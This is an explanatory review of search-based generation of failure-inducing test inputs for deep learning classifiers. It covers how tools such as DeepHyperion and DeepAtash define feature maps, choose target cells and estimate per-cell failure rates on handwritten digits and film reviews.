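# Search-based generation of failure-inducing inputs for deep learning classifiers, aimed at under-represented feature combinations

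## The problem and the parts of the method

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a picture of a digit as one of the numerals 0 to 9, or a film review as "positive" or "negative". In deep learning, the program is a neural network, which learns its behaviour from labelled training examples. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that they keep out of training. In search-based test generation, a search algorithm alters existing inputs step by step until it produces a failure-inducing input, which is one that the classifier gets wrong although the tester knows the correct label. In focused test generation, the tester also decides beforehand what features the failing inputs must have. A feature here is a measurable property that people can interpret, such as the slant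 of a digit or the thickness of its stroke.

### What an average hides

In *DeepAtash*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) trained a small network on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.11% of the test images correctly, but it was likely to misclassify program-generated digits that leaned left, and thin ones that leaned right. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) had found that a network of the same design was very likely to misclassify thin, left-leaning versions of "5". Both results come from digits that a search had altered to make the network fail, so neither gives the error rate on ordinary left-leaning handwriting.

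Test accuracy barely registers a weakness like this, because it is a weighted average. Sort the test images into groups by slant and thickness, and write *w* for a group's share of the test set and *a* for the network's accuracy within the group. Then:

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

If thin, left-leaning digits make up 0.5% of the test set, a network that misclassifies all of them loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. If the test set contains no such digits, the failure doesn't affect measured accuracy at all. Training also gives rare feature combinations little weight, because it normally adjusts a network to do well on average over the training examples, as Chen, Weissl and Stocco note in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026).

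In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The network caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, one of the less common types. Cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but, going by the published counts, roughly seven of the twelve fractures the network missed.

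Besides rarity, the same researchers trace weak performance on some groups to poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations. On a set of limb X-rays, a network did better on one rare group, images showing metal hardware (about 11% of the abnormal cases), than on the set as a whole. So a rare combination of features is a sensible place to look for failures, but it may not contain any.

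Recent papers still report this problem. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes image models that do well on average but fail systematically on particular groups. It finds these groups by clustering a model's mistakes on validation data. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failing groups in medical imaging do not always match the records developers have. Clustering can only sort mistakes the model has made on existing data, whereas a test generator is meant for combinations where such data are scarce or missing.

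### When the mix of inputs changes

A weakness that barely lowers a network's accuracy on the test set can cause many errors in use. If a network correctly classifies 20% of thin, left-leaning digits and 99.5% of all others, its overall accuracy is 99.1% on a test set where 0.5% of the digits are thin and left-leaning. In an office where one digit in ten looks like that, the same network's accuracy falls below 92%.

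Zohdinasab and colleagues call this the development-to-operation shift. It is a covariate shift, in which some kinds of input become more or less common but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, so a leaning "5" is still a "5". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that encounters more rain or fog than its designers allowed for.

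Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, point out that a small representative sample gives a fair estimate of accuracy only while it resembles the inputs in use. Once the two differ, the tester may overestimate accuracy. If the network is accurate, a representative sample also contains very few errors, so developers have few examples to help them repair the network. Their method picks likely failures from unlabelled field data. It found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, but a person still has to label every input it picks. Test generation tries to avoid this manual labelling by altering inputs that already have labels without changing their correct class.

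To aim such a generator, the tester needs a feature map, which is a grid whose axes are features. Every input falls into one box of the grid, called a cell, such as "thin and leaning left". The cell in which the tester wants failures is the target cell. There are three reasons to choose a particular cell. The tester may already know that the classifier fails there and want many varied examples, usually for further training. The classifier may have been mostly right there so far, and the tester wants to find out whether a thorough search can make it fail. Or nobody may have seen an input in that cell, so its failure rate is unknown. Searching an empty cell may produce nothing, since it may be impossible for any digit to have that combination of features.

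Zohdinasab and colleagues ran experiments for all three situations. They had no data from real operation, so they imitated the shift by choosing cells that an earlier search had filled sparsely or left empty. How well their results apply to a real shift is therefore an open question.

### What the search works with

A search needs a signal that it is getting closer to a failure. For classifiers, this signal usually comes from the softmax layer at the end of the network. Softmax takes the exponential of each class's raw score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Testers read these as the network's confidence in each class. DeepHyperion and DeepAtash both use the margin between the confidence in the correct class and the highest confidence in any other class. If an image of a "5" scores 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", the margin is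 0.50. If those scores change to 0.48 and 0.45, the margin falls to 0.03. When the margin is negative, the classifier has misclassified the digit.

Guerriero and colleagues warn that confidence is a good guide to correctness only if the training suited the conditions of use, which a shift in those conditions puts in doubt. This matters less here because the search has the correct label for each input, so it can check each failure directly and uses the margin only to decide which near-misses to pursue.

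The search is evolutionary, a form of organised trial and error. It starts from a seed, an existing labelled input such as a "5" from the test set. Mutation makes a copy with a small random change. A fitness function scores the copy, for instance by the margin above, and in the selection step the scores determine which candidates go on to the next round. The archive stores the best inputs found so far, and the tester receives them when the time runs out.

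Mouret and Clune explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that methods in this family suit problems where a program can score a candidate but cannot calculate which change would improve it. These methods are known for getting stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that every small change makes worse even though much better ones exist further away.

A focused search looks for inputs that lie near the target cell, come close to causing a failure and differ from those already in the archive. One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on any of these criteria and better on at least one. A search with several fitness functions favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, because they are the best compromises it has found.

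Mutation also needs a generative input model, which is an editable representation from which a program can produce the input itself. For a handwritten digit, this can be an outline of smooth curves whose shape depends on a small set of control points. The program moves a point and redraws the image. For film reviews, Zohdinasab and colleagues mutated words and sentences, for example by swapping a word for a synonym. Photographs are harder because nobody can write down a short description that covers them. A generative neural network can serve as the input model instead, and the program then mutates its latent vector, the list of numbers from which the network generates an image. Zohdinasab and colleagues name the need for an input model as their method's main limitation.

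### Moving a stroke and changing pixels

Moving one control point in an image of a "5" slightly to the left bends the stroke and produces a different "5" that somebody might well have written. An adversarial example is the original image with an added grey pattern that is too faint for a person to notice but is calculated to change the network's answer. Much of the early work on testing neural networks produced failures of this second kind.

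The faint pattern tests robustness, which is whether the network withstands disturbances that don't change the image's meaning. The bent stroke tests generalisation, which is whether the network handles valid inputs unlike its training data. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) draws this distinction and places methods that perturb the input directly mainly on the robustness side. The distinction also has a practical use when the goal is to reach a target cell, because an invisible change hardly affects slant or thickness and so leaves the image roughly where it was on the feature map. A series of control-point moves can carry an upright digit into a cell for left-leaning ones.

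Allowing visible changes makes the label less certain, because a visible change may turn a "5" into another digit, while an invisible one almost always leaves it a "5". Chen and colleagues consider a feature irrelevant to the task if changing it alone never alters the correct label. By this test, slant is irrelevant within limits, but a gap in the stroke is relevant, since closing it can change the digit. In the DeepHyperion experiments, some bold fives had a part that formed a circle, and Zohdinasab and colleagues remark that these could count as a "6" or a "9". It is hard to tell whether the network misclassified such an image or the label was no longer correct, and any count of failures depends on the answer.

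### Where the method comes from

The starting point was MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune described in 2015. It divides a space of features into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each, such as the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. This type of search is called illumination search. Feldt and Poulding (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, drew on it to generate test data with chosen features for ordinary software. In 2021 DeepHyperion applied MAP-Elites itself to deep learning, filling a feature map with inputs that cause or nearly cause failures. In 2023 DeepAtash used the same input representation and mutations but aimed the search at a single cell. Both later papers share ideas with Feldt and Poulding's work, but neither cites it.

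Feldt and Poulding generated arithmetic expressions and tried to cover every combination of length (3 to 50 characters) and number of digits (2 to 25). This gives 1,152 cells, many of them impossible because a string cannot have more digits than characters. The best method was hill climbing, which here makes small changes to the generator's settings and keeps those that lead to less crowded cells. It filled 52.7% of the cells on average, in about 236 seconds. Redrawing the same settings at random filled almost as many, between 52.2% and 52.5%, but took from 349 to 980 seconds.

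Changing the generator made a far bigger difference than choosing hill climbing over random redrawing. One random method rose from 49.1% to 52.2% when its generator had more adjustable settings. Feldt and Poulding cautioned other researchers against using a genetic algorithm out of habit. Their experiment tested only how well the methods reach combinations of features. They ran no software on the strings, so it doesn't show how many failures a search would find in those combinations.

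Mouret and Clune give another reason to doubt that a search should aim at one cell. A good solution for one cell may begin as a mutant of a solution from a distant cell, so searching all cells at once can improve the solutions in each. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions than separate searches for each cell. By that reasoning, a broad search could do as well as a focused one even inside the target. But standard MAP-Elites keeps only one solution per cell, and a tester who wants to retrain a classifier needs many.

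More recent work has largely changed the input model. Chen and colleagues use a generative network to alter single features of a picture, such as the glasses on a face. Merabishvili and colleagues also use generative networks, but their 2026 experiments still use small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects.

### The order of the work

The tester first chooses features, finds a way to measure each one and divides their ranges into cells. The tester then picks a target cell for one of the reasons above, builds or borrows an input model that can produce inputs with those features, and runs the search from labelled seeds until time runs out. Each resulting input must be checked: it must still belong to the domain the classifier is meant to handle, and the seed's label must still be correct for it. After this check, the tester can count the failures, see how varied they are and compare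 the yield with that of another generator. Finally, the tester fine-tunes the classifier by training it a little further on some of the failing inputs, and tests it on the rest to see whether it has improved.

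## Defining measurable features and dividing them into cells

A tester who wants failures among thin, left-leaning digits needs a program to measure thinness and slant, because a search produces far more images than anyone can look at. The measurements must also agree with what people mean by those words, or the target cell will fill with digits that a person would describe differently.

### Rating images and choosing metrics

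Zohdinasab and colleagues developed a procedure for defining features and dividing them into cells when they built DeepHyperion. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) describes it again, along with an improved version of the tool, DeepHyperion-CS. The procedure starts with open coding, in which assessors tag examples with categories they make up as they go. Each tag pairs a feature name with a value on a five-point scale, such as a slant from −2 (strongly to the left) to +2 (strongly to the right). The assessors work separately, but their web application lists every name already entered, so they are less likely to use two names for one feature.

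For digits, three members of the research team began with a pilot of 30 MNIST images. Each person rated 20 images, and every image received two ratings. The features they came up with were boldness, discontinuity (how far the stroke breaks into separate pieces) and smoothness (the absence of sharp angles). Two ratings counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point. The assessors agreed on every image for boldness and discontinuity, but on only 66% for smoothness. This standard is lenient, since two people choosing among five values at random would meet it 52% of the time.

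The assessors then met to settle what each feature meant and added a fourth, rotation. The published 100% agreement for rotation means only that everyone accepted its definition, because nobody had rated it in the pilot. Afterwards they split 600 more images between them, with one rating per image. Each rating took up to a minute, so all the tagging took at most eleven hours.

The team then wrote several candidate metrics for each feature and ran them on all 630 images. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human ratings, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. For each feature, they chose the metric with the highest correlation, provided the correlation was statistically significant.

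| Feature | Best metric | Agreement in the pilot | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Moves | 100% | 0.90 |
| Boldness | Luminosity | 100% | 0.67 |
| Rotation | Orientation | Not rated | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness because it failed the test. But with 630 images, any correlation above about 0.08 is significant, so the test removes only metrics that are almost uncorrelated with the ratings. The squared correlation is a stricter measure. It gives the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line relation with the metric accounts for, which is 81% for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and 18% for rotation.

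The low figure for rotation matters because slant defines the cells where the digit classifier looked weakest. A digit that the program places in a left-leaning cell may not look left-leaning to a person. Some of the mismatch could come from raters using the scale differently from one another. Each of the 600 images received only one rating, so nobody can separate the raters' inconsistency from the metric's error.

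### How the digit metrics work

Luminosity is the number of pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and shows a light digit on a dark background, so thicker or longer strokes raise the count. A small bold digit and a large thin one can therefore have the same luminosity. This ambiguity is smaller among digits of one class, and the DeepHyperion-CS experiments used only fives.

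For orientation, the program fits a straight line through all the pixels that aren't completely black and takes its slope. Suppose pixel *i* lies at horizontal position *x*ᵢ and height *y*ᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Measured from the vertical, the slope is:

orientation = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)²

An upright digit scores about 0, a right-leaning one above 0 and a left-leaning one below 0. If the stroke moves half a pixel to the right for every pixel of height, the slope is 0.5, or about 27 degrees from the vertical. But the line depends on where all the pixels are, so a "5" with a long top bar, which has many pixels at the upper right, scores as right-leaning even if its stem is upright. This may be one reason the metric matches human judgement so loosely.

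Moves measures the gaps in a digit. The program converts the image into a vector drawing, divides it into sections and adds up the distances between the end of each section and the start of the next. If section *k* ends at point *e*ₖ and the next one starts at *s*ₖ₊₁, then:

moves = Σ ‖*s*ₖ₊₁ − *e*ₖ‖

Sections that touch add nothing. If the top bar of a "5" is separated from the rest by a gap of 3 pixels across and 4 pixels down, the gap adds 5.

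All these correlations come from ordinary MNIST digits. A search is designed to produce unusual digits, and nobody has checked the metrics against human ratings for those. A cautious tester would also rate a sample of generated digits from the target cell.

### Counting words in film reviews

For film reviews, Zohdinasab and colleagues gave DeepAtash three features: the number of positive words, the number of negative words, and the number of verbs. DeepAtash identifies positive and negative words using the English Opinion Lexicon, a published list of words with their polarity, and finds verbs with the part-of-speech tagger in NLTK, a Python text-processing library. The researchers use the verb count as a rough measure of a review's complexity. These three features did not come from the rating study, which covered only digits and simulated roads.

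Word counts ignore negation. "The acting was not good and the plot was never enjoyable" adds two to the positive count, although both remarks are complaints. Sarcasm and plot summary cause similar errors. For example, an admiring review of a horror film may use the word "evil" many times. The counts also grow with the length of the review, so a cell for many positive and many negative words will contain mostly long reviews, whether or not the reviewers had mixed feelings. Dividing each count by the total number of words would remove the effect of length, but it would define a different feature.

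The counts can still be useful axes if the tester treats them as measures of vocabulary, not opinion. A favourable review full of negative words is a good test for a network that may have learned to add up individual words. But the tester needs to read some of these reviews before reporting the result as a failure on "negative-sounding reviews".

### From a measurement to a cell

To place an input on the feature map, DeepHyperion-CS multiplies each feature value by a scaling factor α and rounds down:

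cell index = ⌊α × value⌋

The factor α is the number of cells the tester wants along the axis, divided by the range of values the tester expects. If a feature runs from 0 to 2 and the tester wants 100 cells, α is 50. A value of 1.37 gives 68.5, which rounds down to cell 68. That cell covers values from 1.36 up to but not including 1.38. Negative values are also rounded down, so −0.31 gives −15.5 and falls in cell −16. With two features, each input gets a pair of indices.

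The map starts empty and grows as inputs arrive. If the first input lands in cell (2, 3) and another in (5, 1), the map spans four columns and three rows, with two of its twelve cells filled. The scaling factors stay fixed during the search. DeepHyperion-CS keeps only the best input in each cell, so if the cell boundaries moved, the program would have to store every input it had generated and choose the best input for each cell again.

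Maps from different runs can end up with different sizes. To compare them, Zohdinasab and colleagues redraw them all afterwards on a common grid:

new index = ⌊*G* × (value − min) / (max − min)⌋

Here *G* is the number of cells along the axis, and the minimum and maximum come from every run of every tool in the comparison. One extreme digit can therefore widen every cell on the axis. A tester who picks a target from a redrawn map should record the feature ranges used to draw that map, because the same cell index may refer to different feature values on another map.

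The choice of metric also affects how the cells divide the inputs. In the experiments on simulated roads, the researchers first measured the sharpness of bends by the smallest turning radius and later switched to its inverse, the maximum curvature. Both metrics give the same order of roads, only reversed. But the radius varied widely among gentle roads, which rarely cause trouble for a self-driving system, so dividing it into equal intervals used much of the grid for uninteresting cases.

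A grid that is too coarse puts upright and leaning digits in the same cell and mixes failures with correct answers. The DeepHyperion-CS paper recommends more than 25 cells per axis as a rule of thumb. If the grid is too fine, neighbouring cells differ by only a pixel or two, and most hold one input or none. Testers use the share of failures in a cell to help choose targets, but that share means little when the cell holds a single input. Very narrow cells are also hard to reach because a single move of a control point can take a digit past them.

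Each extra feature multiplies the number of cells. With 25 cells per axis, two features give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and five give 9,765,625. Even if testing one small image took a millisecond and every new image landed in an empty cell, filling the five-feature map would take 2.7 hours, while the digit experiments were limited to one hour per run. In practice, most of those cells would stay empty. Even on 25 × 25 maps, the fives in the MNIST test set fill only 217 of the 625 cells when the axes are orientation and luminosity, and 88 when they are orientation and moves.

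Adding features also makes a focused search harder, even though it doesn't have to fill the map. A search for thin, left-leaning, unbroken digits must satisfy one more condition than a search for thin, left-leaning ones. Fewer digits meet all three conditions, so the search has fewer nearby seeds to start from. Zohdinasab and colleagues used pairs of features, mainly because two-dimensional maps are easy to read.

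### Letting a network choose the features

Nobody has defined a set of measurable features for ordinary photographs as the team did for digits. Zohdinasab addresses this with DeepTheia, an illumination search that takes its features from the internal layers of a neural network instead of needing human experts to define them. These layers turn an image into a long list of numbers that describe its visual content.

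The network can be the classifier under test or an outside one, and the experiments tried both. The outside network was VGG16, a general-purpose image model. DeepTheia then reduces the list to two numbers by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. If *h* is the list for one image and h̄ is the average list over the training images of that class, the two features are:

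*l*₁ = *w*₁ · (*h* − h̄) and *l*₂ = *w*₂ · (*h* − h̄)

The training images vary most along the direction *w*₁, and *w*₂ is the direction at right angles to it with the next most variation. Each feature is then scaled and rounded as before.

The experiments used impurity to judge a map. A cell's impurity is 1 − (*p*² + *q*²), where *p* is the share of its inputs that are failures and *q* is the share that are correct. It is 0 if all the inputs fail or all are correct, 0.18 if one in ten fails and 0.5 if half of them fail. A low average means that the features separate failures from correct answers. For digits, DeepTheia and DeepHyperion-CS both searched for an hour, moved control points in the same way and used 25 cells per axis. The results are averages over ten runs.

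| Axes of the map | Filled cells (of 625) | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and luminosity | 269 | 0.070 |
| Orientation and luminosity | 289 | 0.031 |
| Orientation and moves | 279 | 0.083 |
| Automatic, from the accurate network under test | 263 | 0.028 |
| Automatic, from VGG16 | 346 | 0.052 |
| Automatic, from a weaker network under test | 357 | 0.169 |

The best automatic map barely improves on the best manual one (0.028 against 0.031). VGG16 covered more of the map, but orientation and luminosity separated the failures better. The weaker network classified only 88% of the test images correctly, and failures were scattered across its map. Its lower accuracy may explain part of the map's high impurity, since a network that fails more often leaves more cells with mixed results.

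Impurity also makes fine grids look better than they are, because a cell with a single input always scores 0. In the experiments with photographs, about 40% of the filled cells held only one image. These experiments used two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with three hours per run and a generative network to alter the pictures. With VGG16 features, the average impurity was 0.011 for "pizza" and 0.047 for "teddy". The experiments had no manual features for comparison. The generated pizzas filled 185 cells on this map, fewer than the 272 filled by the pizza photographs in ImageNet's training set.

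A survey then tested whether people could make sense of the cells. Participants saw four images from one cell next to four from different cells and chose the group whose images were more alike. They chose the single-cell group 78% of the time for both digits and photographs, based on 40 completed questionnaires for each. The comparison was easy because the mixed images came from cells at least nine steps apart. The survey also tested only whether people see a resemblance, not whether they can say what it is, which a tester must do to describe a failure.

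### Clusters instead of a grid

*TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) replaces axes with clusters. It compresses existing inputs into shorter lists of numbers and groups similar ones together. It also automatically chooses among combinations of compression and clustering methods. For each combination, it trains a neural network to predict an input's cluster from the original input and finds the two clusters the network confuses most. It keeps the combination whose most confused pair is easiest to tell apart.

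On MNIST, the best combination had 90 clusters, and the network separated even the worst pair with 94% accuracy. For a set of voice recordings, the best combination still had a pair of clusters that the network separated with 44% accuracy, which is worse than chance. An automatic procedure always returns a map, but some of its regions may have no recognisable boundary.

De Vita and colleagues also asked people to sort images into pairs of clusters after seeing examples of each. For digits, people did better on pairs that were easier for the network, with a correlation of 0.735. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.351 and not statistically significant. When asked how they had sorted the digits, 65% of participants mentioned boldness and 58% orientation, two of the features that the DeepHyperion team had found by hand. The clusters of horse pictures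 differed mostly in background, which was dark in one, white in another and open sky in a third.

The researchers compared their map with one based on DeepHyperion's manual features, again on MNIST. The two maps divided the images quite differently, with a similarity of 0.605 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see which map better grouped misclassified images together, they measured impurity for six classifiers. TopoMap's clusters were purer for three of the classifiers, and the manual cells for the other three.

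In another test, they trained networks with deliberate faults, such as a wrong learning rate, and looked for the smallest groups of clusters or cells that exposed each fault. On average, the faulty network was wrong more often than the sound one on 96% of the images in TopoMap's groups, compared with 88% in DeepHyperion's. For subtler faults, which the full test set had not revealed, the figures were 89% and 77%. These groups contained less than 0.1% of the inputs on average, so the comparison uses very few images.

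### Which features suit a focused search

For digits, automatic features separate failures from correct answers about as well as manual ones do. But a focused search also needs features the tester can interpret, because the tester has to specify the target before the search begins. For example, a post office that expects more left-leaning handwriting can specify a range of orientation values, but not a range of *l*₁, because nobody knows which way a digit leans when *l*₁ is high.

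If the post office has some samples of the new handwriting, it can run those images through the extractor to see which cells they fall into. Automatic features can therefore be used when there are examples of the target, but not when there is only a description. Chen and colleagues' tool Detect uses single attributes from a generative network's latent space, which people can sometimes recognise by watching what changes in the picture as the attribute varies.

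Clusters have another drawback for rare combinations of features, because they form only where inputs already exist. A grid has a cell for thin digits that lean far to the left even if the data contains none. TopoMap can show that a region holds few examples, but it can't identify a region that holds none. De Vita and colleagues leave generating new inputs for a chosen region to future work.

Tagging for manual features takes little time, eleven hours in the digit study. Designing the metrics takes more expertise and may not be feasible for photographs. A readable feature also doesn't necessarily explain a failure. In a separate survey, 29 software engineering researchers looked at ten misclassified fives together with three possible explanations, one of which was the digit's luminosity, orientation and moves. They accepted these feature values as a plausible reason for the mistake in 24%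 of their answers, and accepted none of the explanations in 37%. For misclassified film reviews, 19 researchers accepted the word and verb counts 39% of the time. A tester can use a cell called "thin and leaning left" to locate failures, but their cause may be something that neither axis measures.

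## Finding weak or sparsely covered cells to target

To choose a target, the tester needs to know which cells the classifier handles badly and which contain few inputs. The fives in the MNIST test set leave most of the map empty, and the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the test set is little help. DeepHyperion generates new digits to fill more of the map, and Zohdinasab and colleagues later used its maps to choose the targets for DeepAtash.

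### How DeepHyperion fills the map

In the digit experiments, DeepHyperion drew 900 fives at random from the test set and found each one's cell on the map. It then picked 800 as a starting population, favouring fives that were far apart. Where several fell in the same cell, it kept the one with the smallest margin.

The program then repeated four steps for an hour:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its digit.
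2. Change the copy slightly by moving its control points. If the result is invalid or identical to the original, try again.
3. Measure the new digit's features, run the classifier on it and calculate the margin.
4. Store the new digit if its cell is empty. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever digit has the smaller margin.

Suppose cell (10, 12) holds a "5" with a margin of 0.40. If a mutant lands in the same cell, the program replaces the "5" if the mutant's margin is 0.25 but discards the mutant if its margin is 0.45. The program stores a mutant that lands in the empty cell (9, 12) even if its margin is 0.90. Because the program compares a digit only with others in its own cell, the search can keep an unusual digit that the network still classifies confidently and breed from it later.

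This matters for cells near the edge of the map. If most randomly produced inputs land in the middle, random sampling will hardly ever reach a corner, whereas MAP-Elites can get there through neighbouring cells. Mouret and Clune checked this by evolving small neural networks. Most of the stored networks came from a parent in a nearby part of the map, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. Over many generations, though, a line of descent could cross much of the map.

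DeepHyperion works on one class at a time, as De Vita and colleagues point out, so covering all ten numerals takes ten maps. The published digit results all start from images of fives. Zohdinasab and colleagues say they got similar results for other digits, but they give no figures. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the tool as effective at exploring features and finding faults when a model of the input data is available.

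### Choosing parents by their record

Random selection wastes time on digits whose mutants never earn a place on the map. DeepHyperion-CS therefore gives each stored digit a contribution score:

contribution score = successful placements ÷ selections

A placement is successful if the mutant fills an empty cell or replaces a worse digit. If the search has selected a digit four times and stored three of its mutants, its score is 0.75. A digit that the search has never selected gets a score of 1, so the search soon selects newly added digits.

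The program uses the scores for about half of its selections and chooses at random for the rest. When it uses them, it ranks the digits by score, and with the published settings the top digit is about three times as likely to be chosen as the bottom one. Across all selections, the top digit is about 1.25 times as likely to be chosen as the average digit, and the bottom one about 0.75 times as likely.

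This fairly mild preference made a large difference. Zohdinasab and colleagues found that DeepHyperion-CS exposed failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion for five of six feature pairs (all three for digits and two of three for simulated roads). With orientation and moves as axes, it found over 120 more failing cells and filled almost twice as many cells overall. For moves and luminosity, the two tools' maps looked similar. Both versions also covered more of the map than DLFuzz and DeepJanus, two generators that don't try to cover it.

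Much of the gain came from digits that lean far to the left. DeepHyperion had left a large part of that region empty, and DeepHyperion-CS found many failures there with the same mutations and the same one-hour running time.

DeepHyperion-CS also treats every margin below −0.1 as −0.1, so once a cell holds a clear failure, a more extreme one can't replace it. The tester gains little from a digit that the network gets wrong with even greater confidence, and the limit keeps such digits from dominating the search.

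### Measuring how often a cell fails

A finished map holds one digit per cell, so it shows where failures exist but not how common they are. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore counted every input the search generated, including those it discarded. With orientation and luminosity as axes, DeepHyperion generated an average of 7,292 failing digits per run, far more than a map of 625 cells can hold.

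A cell's failure probability is the share of its inputs that fail in each run, averaged over the runs. For example, a cell with 8 failures in 10 inputs in one run and 6 in 10 in another has a failure probability of 0.7.

Because some cells hold only a handful of inputs, the researchers also calculated a Wilson confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion. If *p* is the share of failures, *n* the number of inputs and *z* a constant set by the confidence level, the lower end of the range is:

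lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The papers count a cell as failing with high confidence if its failure probability is above 0.8 and the lower confidence bound is above 0.65, but they don't state a confidence level. At the usual 95%, *z* is 1.96, and 9 failures in 10 inputs give a lower bound of 0.60, so the cell doesn't qualify. With 18 failures in 20, the same share, the lower bound rises to 0.70 and the cell qualifies. A cell where every input fails still needs at least eight inputs to qualify. With 39 or more inputs, any failure share above 0.8 is enough.

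The missing confidence level matters for small cells. At 90% confidence (*z* = 1.645), a cell with 9 failures in 10 would just pass, with a lower bound of 0.652. A tester who applies the rule should therefore choose a level beforehand and report it.

Wilson's formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. The digits in a cell are often mutants of the same parent and may fail for the same reason, so 20 of them can carry less information than 20 separately written digits. When they do, the interval is too narrow.

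The search also distorts the share of failures in each cell, because it keeps the digit closest to failure and generates new digits from it. Later digits in that cell and its neighbours therefore tend to start close to failure too. This makes the failure probability more useful for ranking cells than for estimating error rates. A value of 0.9 doesn't mean that the network would misread nine in ten handwritten digits with those features.

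The ranking depends on which features are used as axes. Each digit map had several regions with a high failure probability, such as one containing thin, broken fives on the map of moves and luminosity. On simulated roads, DeepHyperion found an average of 143 failures per run with number of turns and minimum turning radius as axes, yet no region of that map had a high failure probability. Those two features did not separate the roads that caused failures from the rest. A tester who gets a map like that should try other features before choosing a target.

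### Failures inside and outside the training data

Zohdinasab and colleagues also placed the training set on the map and compared it with the inputs from DeepHyperion-CS. They counted two groups of cells where the search had found a failure. In one group, the training set had no inputs at all. In the other, it had inputs and the network classified all of them correctly. They left out cells where the network already failed on a training input, because developers could have known about those. For digits, the averages were:

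| Axes of the map | Failing cells with no training inputs | Failing cells where all training inputs were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and luminosity | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Orientation and luminosity | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Orientation and moves | 127.8 | 48.3 |

The right-hand column shows that a filled cell can still contain failures. With moves and luminosity as axes, the search found failures in about 61 cells where the network had learned every training example. Two digits can have equally bold strokes and equally large gaps but quite different shapes, so the network can classify some digits in a cell correctly and still get others wrong.

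The researchers conclude from the larger numbers on the left that failures are harder to find in cells with training data. This doesn't follow from the counts alone, because the search may have reached more cells of one kind. A fair comparison would divide each count by the number of cells of that kind in which the search produced an input.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells for every pair of digit features. For orientation and luminosity, the two columns add up to only 39. In the remaining cells, more than 160, the network would have to have already failed on training digits, but a network with 99.8% test accuracy should make few such mistakes. The maps for the two comparisons may have been drawn on different grids. The table is good evidence that failures occur both inside and outside the training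 set's coverage, but weaker evidence of how many cells are affected.

### Dark, grey and white targets

For DeepAtash, Zohdinasab and colleagues sorted cells by their shade on DeepHyperion's map, where a darker cell has a higher failure probability:

| Target | Condition | What the tester wants |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Failure probability above 0.8 and lower bound above 0.65 | Many varied failures of a known kind, for example for fine-tuning |
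| Grey | At least one input and a failure probability of 0.8 or less | To see whether a thorough search can cause failures where few are expected |
| White | No inputs | Inputs with a missing combination of features, or a check that the combination is possible |

The categories don't cover every cell. A cell with 9 failures in 10 inputs is neither dark nor grey, because the lower bound of its confidence interval is too low for dark at the 95% level and its failure probability is above 0.8, which rules out grey. A tester can generate more inputs in such a cell until the interval narrows.

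The researchers describe grey cells as ones where the classifier generally behaves correctly, but their definition is broad enough to include a cell where three-quarters of the inputs fail. A tester who wants to target cells where the classifier appears to work well should set a much lower limit on the failure rate, such as 0.2. Otherwise, the search may only confirm a weakness that the map already showed.

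The experiments used one target of each kind for every pair of features, giving nine targets each for digits and film reviews. The researchers picked the dark and grey targets at random from cells that held fewer inputs than average.

### Why a cell may stay empty

A cell may be white because no input can have that combination of features. Mouret and Clune add that the search may have failed to find an input that does exist.

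Some digit cells are impossible to fill for geometric reasons. If nearly all 784 pixels are bright, the image is almost a filled square. A straight line fitted through a filled square has no slant, so a cell that combines extreme luminosity with a strong slant must stay empty. Some other cells can contain images, but none that anyone would read as a "5".

The search can also miss cells that valid digits could fill. DeepHyperion missed strongly left-leaning digits that DeepHyperion-CS later found. The rules for valid mutants can also leave cells empty. Zohdinasab and colleagues made DeepHyperion-CS reject any digit whose pixels differ too much from those of its seed, so the search may not reach a cell if none of the 800 seeds is close enough, even though a person might easily write a digit that belongs there.

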